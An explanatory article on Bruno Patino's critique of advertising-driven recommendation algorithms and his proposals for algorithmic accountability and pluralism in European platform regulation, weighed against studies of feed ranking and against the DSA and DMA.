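# Bruno Patino on regulating algorithms and platforms in Europe

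## Who is Bruno Patino, and what does he think is wrong with social platforms?

Bruno Patino is a French journalist, media executive and essayist. He heads Arte France, the French side of the Franco-German public broadcaster Arte, and since 2019 he has written several books about how digital platforms affect attention and public debate. His central claim is that the problem with social networks is less what people post than how the companies spread it. He therefore argues that European law should regulate how messages are distributed before it regulates the messages themselves.

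### A critic from inside the business

Patino started as a reporter for *Le Monde* in Chile, according to the Reuters Institute's *Bruno Patino*. The later dates come from *Bruno Patino*, a speaker profile from the television festival Series Mania. From 1999 to 2008 he worked for the Le Monde group, where he ran Le Monde Interactif, the newspaper's online arm. He then directed the public radio station France Culture until 2010, and ran programmes and digital development at France Télévisions, the public television group, until 2015. From 2007 to 2020 he also directed the journalism school at Sciences Po in Paris. He joined Arte as editorial director in 2015 and became president of Arte France in June 2020. He still held that post in November 2026, when Satellifacts' *Ecole nationale supérieure de la photographie* (2026) reported his appointment to chair the board of the national photography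 school.

Patino became known outside the trade with *La civilisation du poisson rouge* ("The Civilisation of the Goldfish", 2019), a book on the market for attention. He followed it with *Tempête dans le bocal* ("Storm in the Fishbowl", 2022) and *Submersion* (2023). *Le temps de l'obsolescence humaine* ("The Time of Human Obsolescence", 2026) moves on to artificial intelligence and to assistants that make money from personal help with thinking and deciding. It still starts from his earlier diagnosis, as Urteaga (2026) makes clear in a review of the same title.

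Patino has conflicting interests in the matter. Arte runs its own streaming platform, which by his account regularly comes third in French surveys of favourite platforms, behind Netflix and Disney. It also depends on the companies he criticises. In Reflets Magazine's *Bruno Patino (E90), President of Arte France* (2025), he counted 28 million subscribers to Arte's channels on YouTube, Twitch and Instagram. So when he asks for limits on how platforms rank videos, he also speaks for a broadcaster whose audience partly depends on that ranking. He chaired the steering committee of the États généraux de l'information (EGI), the national consultation on news and information that reported in 2024, after the death of Christophe Deloire.

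In April 2025, Patino testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into TikTok that no digital platform had ever paid him (transcript in Assemblée nationale, *Commission d’enquête sur les effets psychologiques de TikTok sur les mineurs*, 2025). He disclosed that he had sat on the expert committee of Google's Digital News Initiative, which assessed news projects seeking support. He described the work as unpaid and independent of Google.

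Patino calls himself a technophile, and he admits that he once shared the early internet-era belief that a free network would correct its own falsehoods. His work also involved chasing clicks. He recalls that when he worked at *Le Monde*'s website, a contractor selling news alerts by text message warned him to send no more than one a week, and to agree on it with his competitors, because readers would find more than that intrusive. By 2019, he says, the average was 46 alerts a day.

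### How an advertising-funded feed works

The attention economy is the business of offering a free service and selling the time users spend on it to advertisers. In *Le métavers, ou l'autre monde* (2022), a podcast discussion from Le Nouvel Esprit Public, Patino broke it into two trades. Users first give the company data in return for a service. The company then uses the data to get more of their time, which it sells to advertisers. A company that began by saving people time can end up taking more of it than it saves, which he calls the economy of fatigue.

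The recommendation algorithm, the software that decides which posts each user sees and in what order, connects the two trades. Designs differ between companies, but the usual sequence runs like this:

1. The system records what a user does: what they open, how long they watch, what they share, where they stop scrolling.
2. When the user opens the app, it gathers a shortlist of posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
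3. For each post it estimates the chance that this particular user will like it, reply to it, share it or keep watching.
4. It multiplies each chance by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and sorts the posts by total score.
5. It places advertisements among them, watches what happens and feeds the result back into the next round of estimates.

Most of the politics is in step 4. In an invented example, a reply counts ten times as much as a like. A calm article has a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. An insulting post has a 3% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.03 + 0.60 = 0.63. The insulting post ranks higher even though it is less likely to get a like. This can happen without anyone at the company favouring insults, if the company gives replies more weight because they keep people on the app.

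Patino insisted on the podcast that an algorithm does exactly what its makers ask of it, which is to maximise advertising revenue. He treats this as a historical accident, because Facebook could have charged a subscription or relied on volunteers, as Wikipedia does. He dates the shift to 2006–2008, when he says Google and Facebook went public, the smartphone arrived and social networks took off. The dates are loose (Google listed in 2004 and Facebook in 2012), though the iPhone did appear in 2007, and permanent connection matters more to his argument than the stock market listings do.

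### Anger, and the missing context

The first half of Patino's diagnosis is that platforms give the most impulsive and tribal messages more prominence than the rest. If a company ranks messages by what they earn, it will favour the ones people look at while busy with something else and pass on fastest. Emotional messages do best, and Patino told the inquiry that anger and rage spread better than joy and laughter. He grants that most posts are harmless, and cites counts in which only 3 to 5% of accounts have anything to do with disinformation, harassment and the like. But when platforms say they hold up a mirror to society, he answers that their ranking distorts the picture.

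The second half, which he thinks analysts underrate, concerns context rather than advertising. People have always judged a remark partly by where they heard it, and they give a claim made at a café counter different weight from one made in a lecture hall. A social network puts the newspaper, the café, the classroom and the sales pitch into one stream, and users have to work out which is which. An account name helps a little, since people take the news agency AFP more seriously than a user called Toto27. But Patino says sociological studies, which he did not name to the deputies, show that the account matters less than the platform on which people meet it. As a result, he says, people lose their bearings and their trust.

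Researchers have studied a similar idea for years under the name "context collapse", but they have mostly looked at speakers who face several audiences at once, while Patino focuses on the listener. He offers examples rather than measurements, so this half of his diagnosis is plausible and largely untested.

The mixing of contexts still matters to his argument, because if it does harm by itself, a network without advertising would have the same problem. It also explains his scepticism about policing content. He tells a story, which he presents as hearsay, about a trial run for Facebook's Oversight Board, the body that reviews the company's moderation decisions. Offices around the world had to judge a picture of a smiling Californian girl with the thought bubble "let's kill all men". The New York office saw an obvious joke, while the office in Uganda wanted it banned as hate speech. Patino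 argues that any single rule for that picture has to cut something out of somebody's context or culture.

### The postman who chooses the letters

Patino fairly paraphrases the standard defence of platform executives, which is that they only deliver the mail, and nobody hugs the postman for bringing a love letter or sues him for bringing a hateful one. He replies that this postman delivers some letters a thousand or two thousand times more often than others, and takes them to people they weren't addressed to. These figures are rhetorical, since he gave no source for them. His argument doesn't depend on them, because any systematic difference in delivery is enough to contradict the claim of neutrality.

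By 2025 he had added a second postal comparison. He told the inquiry that if Elon Musk bought La Poste, the French would not accept him deciding which letters get delivered, and would demand guarantees of neutrality. The comparison reflects Patino's view that Musk uses ranking on his network, X, for ideological as well as commercial ends.

From this he concludes that platforms are neither publishers, because they do not create what they carry, nor pipes, because a hidden organiser arranges the flow. He calls them accelerators and amplifiers, and compares the algorithm to a volume knob. Marc-Olivier Padis, one of the podcast's panel, objected that he had contacts on social networks whose posts he never saw, and that turning the volume down that far amounts to selection. Padis has a point, since newspapers also print letters and opinion pieces that their staff did not write, and choosing what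 to print is a large part of what makes them publishers. Patino's practical reason for refusing the label is stronger. Treating Mark Zuckerberg as the publisher of Facebook would make him answerable for everything anyone shares there, which would return the law to judging individual messages.

Patino blames American law for how long the postman defence has lasted. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. He told the deputies that social networks grew up under its protection, and that it gave legal force to "net neutrality", by which he meant that pipes cannot answer for what flows through them. He is right about the protection but confuses Section 230 with net neutrality, the principle that internet access providers should carry all traffic on equal terms. Section 230 never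 required platforms to be neutral, and it expressly protects those that remove material in good faith. His objection to the reasoning behind the immunity is still a strong one.

He proposes instead a responsibility for amplification itself. He concedes that nobody has yet defined the nature of this responsibility, and he calls the attempt to do so "algorithmic accountability."

### Twelve people and 59 million followers

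Patino's favourite evidence of amplification comes from the Covid pandemic. In the 2022 podcast he said that 12 people were behind 60 to 70% of the anti-vaccine messages reaching 59 million people. He added that most people who followed the 12 did so because the algorithm had suggested it.

The figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *The Disinformation Dozen* (2021). The Center, a campaigning non-profit, picked twelve prominent opponents of vaccination in advance, for their large followings, heavy output or fast growth. Its researchers then collected 483 pieces of anti-vaccine content from links posted in 30 anti-vaccine Facebook groups between 1 February and 16 March 2021, and used Facebook's analytics tool to count how often people had posted or shared those links across the site. They counted 689,404 posts and shares, of which 503,896, or 73%, were of material traced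 to the twelve. On Twitter, in a sample of 123,494 anti-vaccine tweets, the share was only 17%. Pooling the two samples gives the famous 65%, which mostly reflects Facebook because the Facebook count is more than five times larger.

Patino's retelling departs from this in three places:

- The 59 million are not the audience of the twelve. The Center gave 59.2 million as the combined following of 425 anti-vaccine accounts. That is a sum across accounts and platforms, so one person can count several times.
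- The 65% describes shares within two samples. The Facebook sample left out anything without a link, such as a worried parent's own post.
- The report did not measure how people came to follow anyone. It mentions earlier work by the Center in which Instagram recommended vaccine misinformation, but that does not show that *most* followers arrived that way. This is the part Patino called the most interesting, and the report gives it no support.

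The first error was circulating before he repeated it. A news story carried by HSToday attributed the whole 59 million to the twelve and noted that the White House had cited the report.

Facebook disputed the study. In *How We’re Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders*, Bickert (2021), the company's vice president for content policy, called the sample narrow and unrepresentative and objected that the Center had not explained how it chose the 30 groups. She put the twelve's share of all views of vaccine-related content on Facebook at about 0.05%.

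Both numbers can be true. The Center counted shares of anti-vaccine links, while Facebook counted views of everything about vaccines, true or false, including health agencies' advice. Imran Ahmed, the Center's chief executive, made this objection within hours. In *Fact-Checking Facebook's Latest Disinformation Campaign*, Ahmed (2021) also complained that Facebook's figure left out other people's reposts of the twelve's material, and that the company still would not say how many users had seen vaccine misinformation. By then Facebook had removed some of the twelve's accounts, and he put their remaining following on Facebook and Instagram at 6.3 million. That November, in *Statement for the Record* (Ahmed, 2021), he told Congress that documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed that Facebook's own researchers had found the Center's results largely correct, though he is hardly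 a neutral reader of those documents.

Bickert is right that 483 links from hand-picked groups cannot represent a whole platform. Still, a small number of producers probably did supply a large part of the anti-vaccine links that circulated on Facebook in early 2021. This isn't the evidence Patino needs, because it concerns who made the material rather than how much the ranking added to its spread.

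The title of Patino's best-known book comes from the claim that a goldfish can pay attention for eight seconds and a millennial for nine. He heard it from a Google engineer at a YouTube seminar in Madrid. In Reimagining the Internet's *Internet of Goldfish with Bruno Patino*, he says he does not know whether it is true, and he told the French podcast that he never checked it. He was struck by the engineer's delight at the challenge of winning people back every nine seconds. The anecdote is useful as an illustration of the industry's attitude, but not as evidence about human attention.

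### Does the ranking polarise people?

There is now better evidence than the twelve on whether ranking rewards anger. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for about 800 users in early 2023 with those the same users would have seen in chronological order. Among the political tweets the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. The users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had chosen for them. These results support Patino's image of a distorting mirror, though about half of the political tweets in the chronological feed were also angry.

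In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested whether such a feed changes people, without needing the company's permission. Their software reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, using a language model to spot posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. Volunteers who were shown fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the opposing party, and those who were shown more felt colder, by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale in each case. The shift is small, but ten days is a short time, and Democrats and Republicans reacted alike. The experiment shows that the position of hostile posts affects how people feel about the other party, but it did not compare X's own algorithm with having none.

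In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues describe randomly assigning nearly 5,000 active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their views became more conservative on policy priorities, the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Dislike of the other party did not measurably change in either direction. Moving people back to the chronological feed did not reverse the shift in opinion, probably because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off.

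This evidence supports Patino's argument better than his own example did. It shows that ranking changes whom people choose to follow, and that the effects continue after the ranking is turned off. It also fits his remark about Musk, who had owned the company since 2022, although a rightward tilt in the output does not prove that anyone intended it. However, the study found no effect on polarisation in the strict sense of mutual hostility.

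*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Andrew Guess and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest earlier test, which the researchers ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. For three months, they gave a chronological feed to part of a sample of some 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. These users spent much less time on the apps, as Patino's account of the business model predicts. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more content from untrustworthy sources on both apps. Their political attitudes, including hostility to the other party, did not detectably change.

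Meta's defenders have relied on that null result, but it is weaker than it looks. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking during the study. These changes cut the amount of untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed, so the comparison group was not seeing the normal algorithm. The study also switched the algorithm off for people who had already spent years with it, a limitation that Gauthier and colleagues' second result exposes. And it changed the feed for individuals while everyone around them, including the politicians and newspapers writing the posts, kept posting to suit the old ranking.

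## What rules does he want for recommendation algorithms?

In the 2022 podcast from Le Nouvel Esprit Public, Patino sorted the possible remedies under three headings: correct the machine, govern the monsters and build the alternative. He didn't define these terms there, but the machine is evidently the recommendation algorithm, the monsters are the companies that own it, and the alternative means networks that don't depend on advertising. His most specific proposals concern the algorithm. He wants companies to answer for what their algorithms do to people, and he wants users to be able to choose an algorithm made by someone else.

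### Why not police the messages or the users?

Patino thinks that rules on messages fail because they ignore context, as when Facebook's offices in New York and Uganda disagreed about the same joke. He also thinks the companies are comfortable with such rules, because if harm comes from outside the platform, a company can offer to help remove it without changing its business. Its executives can also present an attack on the platform as an attack on everyone who uses it.

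Patino thinks it is very hard to exclude anyone from a platform, except robots. His example is Donald Trump, whom the big networks removed after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Patino says platforms would be glad for governments to tell them who may take part, since that would relieve them of the decision. But somebody would still have to decide on what grounds, and on which subjects, a person loses the right to speak.

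He said the companies refuse outright any rule on how a message spreads, because their profits depend on it. Distinguishing these rules from rules on content was fair in 2022, since Mark Zuckerberg had publicly asked governments for rules on harmful content in 2019. But American platforms now fight content rules as well. In January 2025, Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and accused Europe of institutionalising censorship. Patino had noticed the change by April 2025, when he told the Assemblée nationale inquiry into TikTok that the whole tech industry was lining up behind the American government in the hope of total deregulation.

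He has a good case against content rules for insults, rumours and bad jokes, but it doesn't extend to everything people post, though he doesn't spell this out. Images of child abuse are illegal in every context, and a platform has to remove them however few people see them.

### Secret recipe, known ingredients

Patino explains algorithmic accountability by comparing platforms with the food industry. A food company may keep its recipe secret, but the public must be able to know the ingredients and the effects on health. Similarly, a platform would keep its formula secret but be accountable for the results.

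Patino told the podcast's host, Philippe Meyer, that he was no fanatic for transparency, although people often describe him as a campaigner for transparent algorithms and Meyer had introduced him in roughly those terms. He gave the deputies two reasons on 23 April 2025: trade secrecy covers some of what an algorithm does, and very few people can follow how it changes from day to day. Rayna Stamboliyska, a cybersecurity consultant who also testified that morning, partly supported him. She said that independent auditors had recently given X, Meta and TikTok poor marks under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on platforms, and that 99% of people don't read such reports.

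His rules would still require some disclosure, though. In the podcast he described the opacity and centralisation of algorithms as central to the problem, and a list of ingredients is a form of disclosure. For a feed, the ingredients would presumably be the signals it uses and the weight the company gives to each. Patino hasn't said how detailed the list should be.

He traces the idea to a 2019 report on Facebook by a group of French officials led by Benoît Loutrel. The group had worked with the company to study how it moderates content. It proposed that a public authority supervise the systems large networks use, much as a bank supervisor checks a bank's controls without approving each loan. It also proposed three duties for the networks, which were transparency about ranking, transparency about moderation, and a duty of care towards users. Loutrel's group therefore relied more on disclosure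 than Patino does.

He also cited the Algorithmic Accountability Act in the United States, which he credited to the Biden administration. The parallel is loose, since members of Congress proposed the bill but Congress never passed it, and its 2022 version dealt mainly with automated decisions about things like jobs, credit and housing.

### Who measures the harm, and against what?

Patino told the deputies that accountability should start with prevention, then move to warnings and finally prohibition, as it would for manufacturers whose food poisons people or makes them obese. Investigators can often trace an outbreak of food poisoning to one factory within days, but obesity takes years and has many causes, so it is rarely possible to blame one manufacturer. Damage to attention or mental health looks much more like obesity. Stamboliyska, who has worked a good deal with statistics, told the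 inquiry that she was reluctant to speak of a causal link between TikTok and worse mental health, though she accepted that images on social networks affect how young people see themselves.

The harms he lists have also changed. In 2022 he wanted to measure polarisation and the spread of the most outrageous messages, and in 2025 he mentioned mental health and attention. These need different tests, and he hasn't said who should run them. If the companies ran them, they would have a conflict of interest. At an earlier hearing before the Assemblée nationale's culture committee, a speaker compared platforms' assessments of their own risks to asking Monsanto to assess the health risks of its weedkiller, glyphosate.

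An independent assessor would still have to choose a baseline and a measure, and the choice of measure matters as much as the choice of assessor. The obvious baseline is a chronological feed, but the one that Guess and colleagues tested on Facebook was both less uncivil and less trustworthy than Facebook's algorithmic feed. A regulator worried about insults would therefore conclude that the algorithm does harm, while one worried about false news would conclude that it does good.

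Outsiders can establish some of an algorithm's effects without the company's help, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X. But the software for such experiments usually runs in a web browser and is hard to use on phones, where most people read their feeds. Outsiders also can't see the experiments that a company runs on its own users. Stamboliyska said that TikTok was unwilling to give researchers data that the DSA entitles them to.

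Patino's remark about daily changes makes this harder for him too. Experiments take weeks, and by the time researchers have a result, the company can reply that it concerns an old version. A regulator could get round this by making each large platform keep a random group of users on a simpler feed all the time, and by giving inspectors the comparison. The company wouldn't have to publish any code, but it would have to let the inspectors in, because accountability would be weak without access for somebody independent. This seems the best way to complete his analogy with food companies, which can keep their recipes from competitors but can't keep inspectors out of the factory.

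It is also unclear what the final step would prohibit. Patino told the deputies that banning TikTok would seem logical to him politically and philosophically, but he feared that another app with the same addictive model would replace it. If he is right, the law should prohibit a harmful design, so that the replacement can't use it either.

### A feed edited by *Le Monde*

Measuring harm still lets the company choose the algorithm. Algorithmic pluralism would limit that power by requiring platforms to let users choose among several recommendation algorithms, including ones made by others. Patino was already thinking along these lines in 2022, when he said he dreamed of a "discovery" algorithm that would show him things he had never seen. He conceded that it would succeed less often than one that offers another cat video. He also recalled a proposal by Jack Dorsey, Twitter's former chief executive,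 to let users choose the effect they want from an algorithm without having to deal with the formula.

The EGI turned this into a policy proposal. Patino had succeeded Bruno Lasserre, who chaired its steering committee until January 2024. A technology group led by Sébastien Soriano, a former chairman of the French telecoms regulator Arcep, did the detailed work, according to the profile *Sébastien Soriano*. His background probably explains the group's long-term aim of "dégroupage", or unbundling, the term for the telecoms rule that made the former telephone monopoly open its lines to competitors.

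The steering committee adopted the idea as proposal 11 in the États généraux de l'information's *Protéger et développer le droit à l'information* (2024), its final report of 12 September 2024. The title calls for "un pluralisme effectif des algorithmes", and the text opens by declaring that algorithms have taken power and that people must take it back. The substance is more technical. The committee wanted platforms to stop offering recommendation and moderation as a single package, so that users could choose each function from different suppliers. It described several degrees of openness:

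- The platform offers more choice among its own functions.
- Users install plug-ins that change what they see, and platforms may not use their terms of service to get in the way. One existing plug-in, Tournesol, recommends videos on the basis of its users' ratings.
- Outside suppliers run software between the platform and the user, or build complete apps that draw on the platform's data.

Patino told the deputies that he and Soriano imagined that newspapers such as *Le Monde*, *Le Figaro*, *Libération* and *L'Humanité* could each offer their own algorithm for ordering the feed on X, and could put messages in context. He admitted that this might seem unrealistic. In the written proposal, which names no newspapers, traditional media would rank posts according to their editorial line, with French and European AI companies as partners.

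An invented example shows what would change. Suppose three posts about a rail strike could appear in a user's feed. The platform ranks them by how likely the user is to react. The newspaper gives each post up to five points for sourcing and up to five for usefulness, and subtracts up to five for insults.

| Invented post | Chance of a reaction | Sourcing | Usefulness | Insults | Newspaper's score |
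|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous video mocking the transport minister | 12% | 0 | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| Union notice listing the cancelled trains | 5% | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Reporter's thread on the rail budget, with documents | 3% | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |

The platform puts the video first and the reporter's thread last, and the newspaper reverses the order. A second newspaper that counts usefulness double would give the union notice 12 points and the thread 11, so it would put the notice first. The user can still reach the video by scrolling down. The idea appeals to Patino because it changes what people see without anyone deciding what they may post.

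The example also leaves out how the newspaper would score millions of posts. No newsroom can do this by hand, so in practice the newspaper would use a language model, which it would have to pay for. If it sold advertising in the feed, it would have the same reason as X to keep people scrolling.

### Would anyone use it?

The DSA already obliges large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, and most seemed to be complying with a plain chronological feed. The committee itself called this an unsatisfactory alternative and expected very few people to use it. It also acknowledged that decentralised networks, which give users more control, had met with limited success because most users had stayed on the big networks.

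The committee's best counterexample was Bluesky, where users can build and share their own feeds. Bluesky shows that the technology works, but it is weaker evidence of demand, because people who join a small network are already willing to leave the usual ones. The committee reasonably concluded that the dominant networks have to offer this choice themselves.

Milli and colleagues' findings on Twitter give some reason to think that users would like a better ranking, at least for political posts. But people tend to keep the default setting. Soriano's group pointed to consent forms for personal data, where long lists of settings lead people to accept the default. It wanted designers to make the choice of algorithm simple and appealing. Even then, the people who chose *Le Monde*'s feed would probably be those who already read newspapers, not the users Patino worries about most. Pluralism therefore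 can't replace accountability for the default feed, which most people would keep using.

The committee's short proposal understates the privacy problem. To rank someone's feed, an outside supplier needs to know which posts are available to that person, and some of these may come from friends who never agreed to share anything with *Le Figaro*. Facebook had a similar problem when a quiz app harvested data about its users' friends and passed it to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In *Cultiver la richesse des réseaux* (2024), the Conseil national du numérique supported opening networks to outside suppliers, provided that privacy was protected and the suppliers were subject to legal controls. Bluesky limits the data exchanged by having the outside service return only a list of posts, which the app then fetches. This is easier on Bluesky because posts there are public. On Facebook, the safest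 arrangement would be for the supplier to send its ranking software to the platform, so that private posts never leave it.

Feeds controlled by newspapers could also be politically one-sided. A reader of *L'Humanité*, historically the Communist Party's newspaper, might get a left-wing feed, and a reader of *Le Figaro* a conservative one. Soriano's group noted research showing that users' own choices play a large part in closing them off from other views, which weakens the case for giving them more choice as a remedy. Mediapart, an investigative news site, objected more broadly that the EGI's steering committee blamed technology almost exclusively and overlooked the political and economic actors who threaten the right to know, some of them inside the media. On that view, giving newspapers control of feeds could strengthen their owners, such as the Dassault family's industrial group, which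 owns *Le Figaro*.

Patino can answer that readers know the political leanings of *Le Figaro* and *L'Humanité*, while users of X have no similar guide to how it ranks posts. A newspaper's name on a feed restores some of the context that he says social networks destroy. This answers the charge of hidden bias well, but it doesn't show that such feeds would make people less hostile to one another. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues suggests that they might if newspapers ranked hostile posts lower, but the proposal doesn't require newspapers to do that.

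The press would also gain from the plan, and Soriano's group included the president of Média Figaro and the digital director of Radio France. A newspaper with its own ranking would be tempted to put its own articles first, so any such right would need a rule against that.

### TikTok, teenagers and school

Patino is much less sure what the rules for children should be. He told the deputies that giving them TikTok before the age of 16 "produit des catastrophes", and that they need extra protection until about 15 or 16. But he wondered whether they would obey a ban, since forbidden things are attractive. He said part of him favoured barring TikTok until 18, while another part would prefer a less lethal tool for everyone. A few minutes later he put the age at 16 or 17, and added that he was glad not to be a legislator.

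When a deputy suggested banning smartphones for under-15s, Patino doubted that a total ban would work. He would keep phones out of schools and have children put them away before bed. He generally trusts a mix of regulation, moderation and education more than prohibition, mainly because people find ways round prohibitions.

Education matters more to him than accountability or pluralism. He wants children to learn early when and where to disconnect, what an algorithm is, and how to work out what kind of message they are seeing. He says schools should teach pupils about being connected without becoming connected themselves. He distinguishes this from teaching them to read a newspaper, although the EGI's first proposal under his chairmanship did include wider access for pupils to professional news media. He mentioned that Finland teaches such judgement to everyone, whereas France leaves it largely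 to volunteers. He offered the deputies no evidence that these lessons reduce the time children spend on TikTok. He also says that nobody of any age can resist the app, which makes it slightly odd to rely on self-control.

Parliament went further than he had advised. On 21 July 2026 it voted to bar under-15s from social networks, starting with new accounts on 1 September and extending to existing ones in January 2027. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, struck the ban down on 14 August. According to Xinhua's *Le Conseil constitutionnel français censure l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux* (2026), the judges accepted the aim of protecting minors but found the ban too general, because it did not distinguish between platforms by their features, content or risks, or consider each child's situation. They also objected that every user would have to prove their age, without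 sufficient privacy safeguards.

Stamboliyska had used online groups for young people with eating disorders to show the inquiry why a child's situation matters. These groups can make the illness worse, but she cited research by the sociologists Antonio Casilli and Paola Tubaro, who found that the groups also provide essential support and argued against banning them.

The government sent a new version to Brussels on 14 September, according to Satellifacts' *Réseaux sociaux / Interdiction* (2026). Leduc's *Écrans des adolescents* (2026) reports that this version favours removing addictive features over a general block on platforms. This made it closer to Patino's thinking than the law the judges struck down, because it dealt with how the product works. If the features are removed only for children, platforms will still have to check users' ages. Removing them for everybody would avoid those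 checks and come closer to the less lethal tool that half of him wanted.

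## Does he think the EU's platform laws are enough?

Patino thinks the EU's two platform laws are a good start, but he has become less confident that Europe can build on them. In June 2022 he told Le Nouvel Esprit Public that he welcomed the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest digital companies use their market power. He replied to critics who wanted more that the European Commission's change of direction was "très spectaculaire" given where it had started, because it no longer treated digital services as just another market to organise. He spoke as if the DMA were already law, though the European Parliament didn't hold its final vote on the two texts until that July. In his interview with Reimagining the Internet that spring, he was "reasonably optimistic" that European rules would make platforms open up to one another.

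By April 2025 he was more pessimistic. He told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that the DSA was beginning to write algorithmic accountability into law, and that a revision could build on its existing elements to add algorithmic pluralism. But he expected changes to be hard to impose, because the EU had struggled to agree on the DSA even in a completely different geopolitical climate, before the tech industry aligned itself with Washington. He also described his own proposals as second best, because he would rather Europe had its own networks.

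### What the laws already require

The DSA's heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The DMA applies to designated "gatekeepers", including Meta, Google's owner Alphabet and TikTok's owner ByteDance. Together, the two laws cover a good part of his programme.

| What his programme needs | What the law provides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
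| A list of the algorithm's ingredients | DSA, Article 27: platforms must explain the main parameters of their ranking and why some matter more | Mostly met |
| Measurement of its effects | DSA, Article 34: very large platforms must assess the risks of their design and algorithms every year | Partly met |
| Responsibility for those effects | DSA, Article 35: they must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks | Partly met |
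| Independent checks | DSA, Articles 37 and 40: yearly outside audits, and access to data for researchers | Met on paper |
| A choice of algorithms | DSA, Article 38: very large platforms must offer at least one option without profiling | Partly met |
| Algorithms made by others | Nothing | Absent |
| Data that follows the user | DMA, Article 6(9): free, continuous transfer in real time | Met on paper, for gatekeepers |
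| Exchange between networks | DMA, Article 7: messaging services only | Partly met |

Article 27 requires a platform to name the most important signals its algorithm uses, but doesn't require it to publish the weight it gives to a reply or a like. That should suit Patino, who never asked for the full formula.

Articles 34 and 35 come closest to algorithmic accountability. The risks they list include harm to mental well-being and to civic discourse, which covers most of what Patino wants to measure. Article 35 also lists changing the recommendation algorithm as a possible remedy. But the company makes the first assessment itself, and the law doesn't set a baseline feed for comparison or a level of harm at which the company must act. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for managing a risk badly, which is narrower than holding it responsible for the harm.

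The company also chooses and pays its auditor. Stamboliyska told the deputies that Wikipedia was the only large platform to receive a positive opinion in the first round of audits. A company that receives a less favorable opinion has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

When she complained in April 2025 about researchers' access to TikTok, part of Article 40 wasn't yet working. Researchers could request public data, but they couldn't request internal data until October 2025, after the Commission had settled the procedure. Under its rules, approved researchers may request, for example, the results of A/B tests, the experiments companies run on their own users. Such data could supply much of the evidence on ranking that outsiders lack, although a company can ask to amend a request to protect trade secrets.

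When Patino spoke of elements to build on, he probably had Articles 27 and 38 in mind for the choice of algorithm. Article 27 also requires platforms that offer several rankings to let users switch easily between them. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop putting Dutch users back on the profiled feed after they had chosen another. But neither article obliges a platform to accept an outsider's algorithm, so *Le Monde*'s feed for X would need a new law. The Commission must evaluate the whole DSA by November 2027, which is the obvious occasion to propose one.

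Patino compares data portability to letting mobile customers keep their number when they change operator. He wants Facebook users to be able to take their old photos with them when they move to another network. The comparison makes portability seem more useful than it is. Keeping a number was useful only because the telephone networks already connected to one another, but moving photos to a new social network doesn't let someone reach their friends on the old one.

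Interoperability would solve that problem, but the DMA requires it only for messaging. Meta has to connect WhatsApp and Messenger to smaller services that ask. In November 2025 it announced that WhatsApp users in Europe could start exchanging messages with users of two little-known apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. Signal and Threema, which compete with WhatsApp on privacy, had declined to connect because they feared it would weaken that privacy. Patino was right that the law would open closed platforms a little, but it has done so in messaging, where he needs it least. The DMA requires the Commission to consider extending the duty to social networks when it reviews the law.

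### Has the Commission used its powers?

On the day Patino testified, 23 April 2025, the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the DMA. Meta had made Facebook and Instagram users choose between paying for a subscription and accepting personalised advertising, and the Commission decided that Meta should also have offered them a free version that used less of their data. The decision directly addressed the trade of data for services that Patino describes, but the fine was little more than 0.1 per cent of Meta's revenue for 2024.

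The DSA had already produced something like the prohibition he wants as a last resort. In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave users points for watching videos. The Commission opened a case because TikTok had not first assessed the risk of addiction. Within 105 days, TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards throughout the EU and not to evade the commitment by launching another scheme. For this feature at least, that addresses Patino's fear that companies will relaunch whatever the authorities ban.

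The case against TikTok's main app goes further. On 6 February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that the app's addictive design breaks the DSA, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. It also found TikTok's screen-time and parental controls too weak. Patino had told the deputies that he would like to know how many people used such controls, since they contradict the company's business model. The Commission suggested that TikTok might have to disable infinite scrolling and change the recommendation algorithm itself. Those measures are very close to what Patino asks for, but the finding is not binding, and TikTok can contest it or offer changes before any decision.

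The first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue ticks, a poor register of advertisements and obstacles to researchers, not for ranking. In October 2025 the Commission had also provisionally accused Meta and TikTok of making public data too hard for researchers to obtain, which supports Stamboliyska's complaint. The inquiry into X's ranking has moved more slowly. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, asked for internal documents about the algorithm in January 2025, and widened the inquiry a year later to cover X's move to a recommendation system based on Musk's AI model, Grok.

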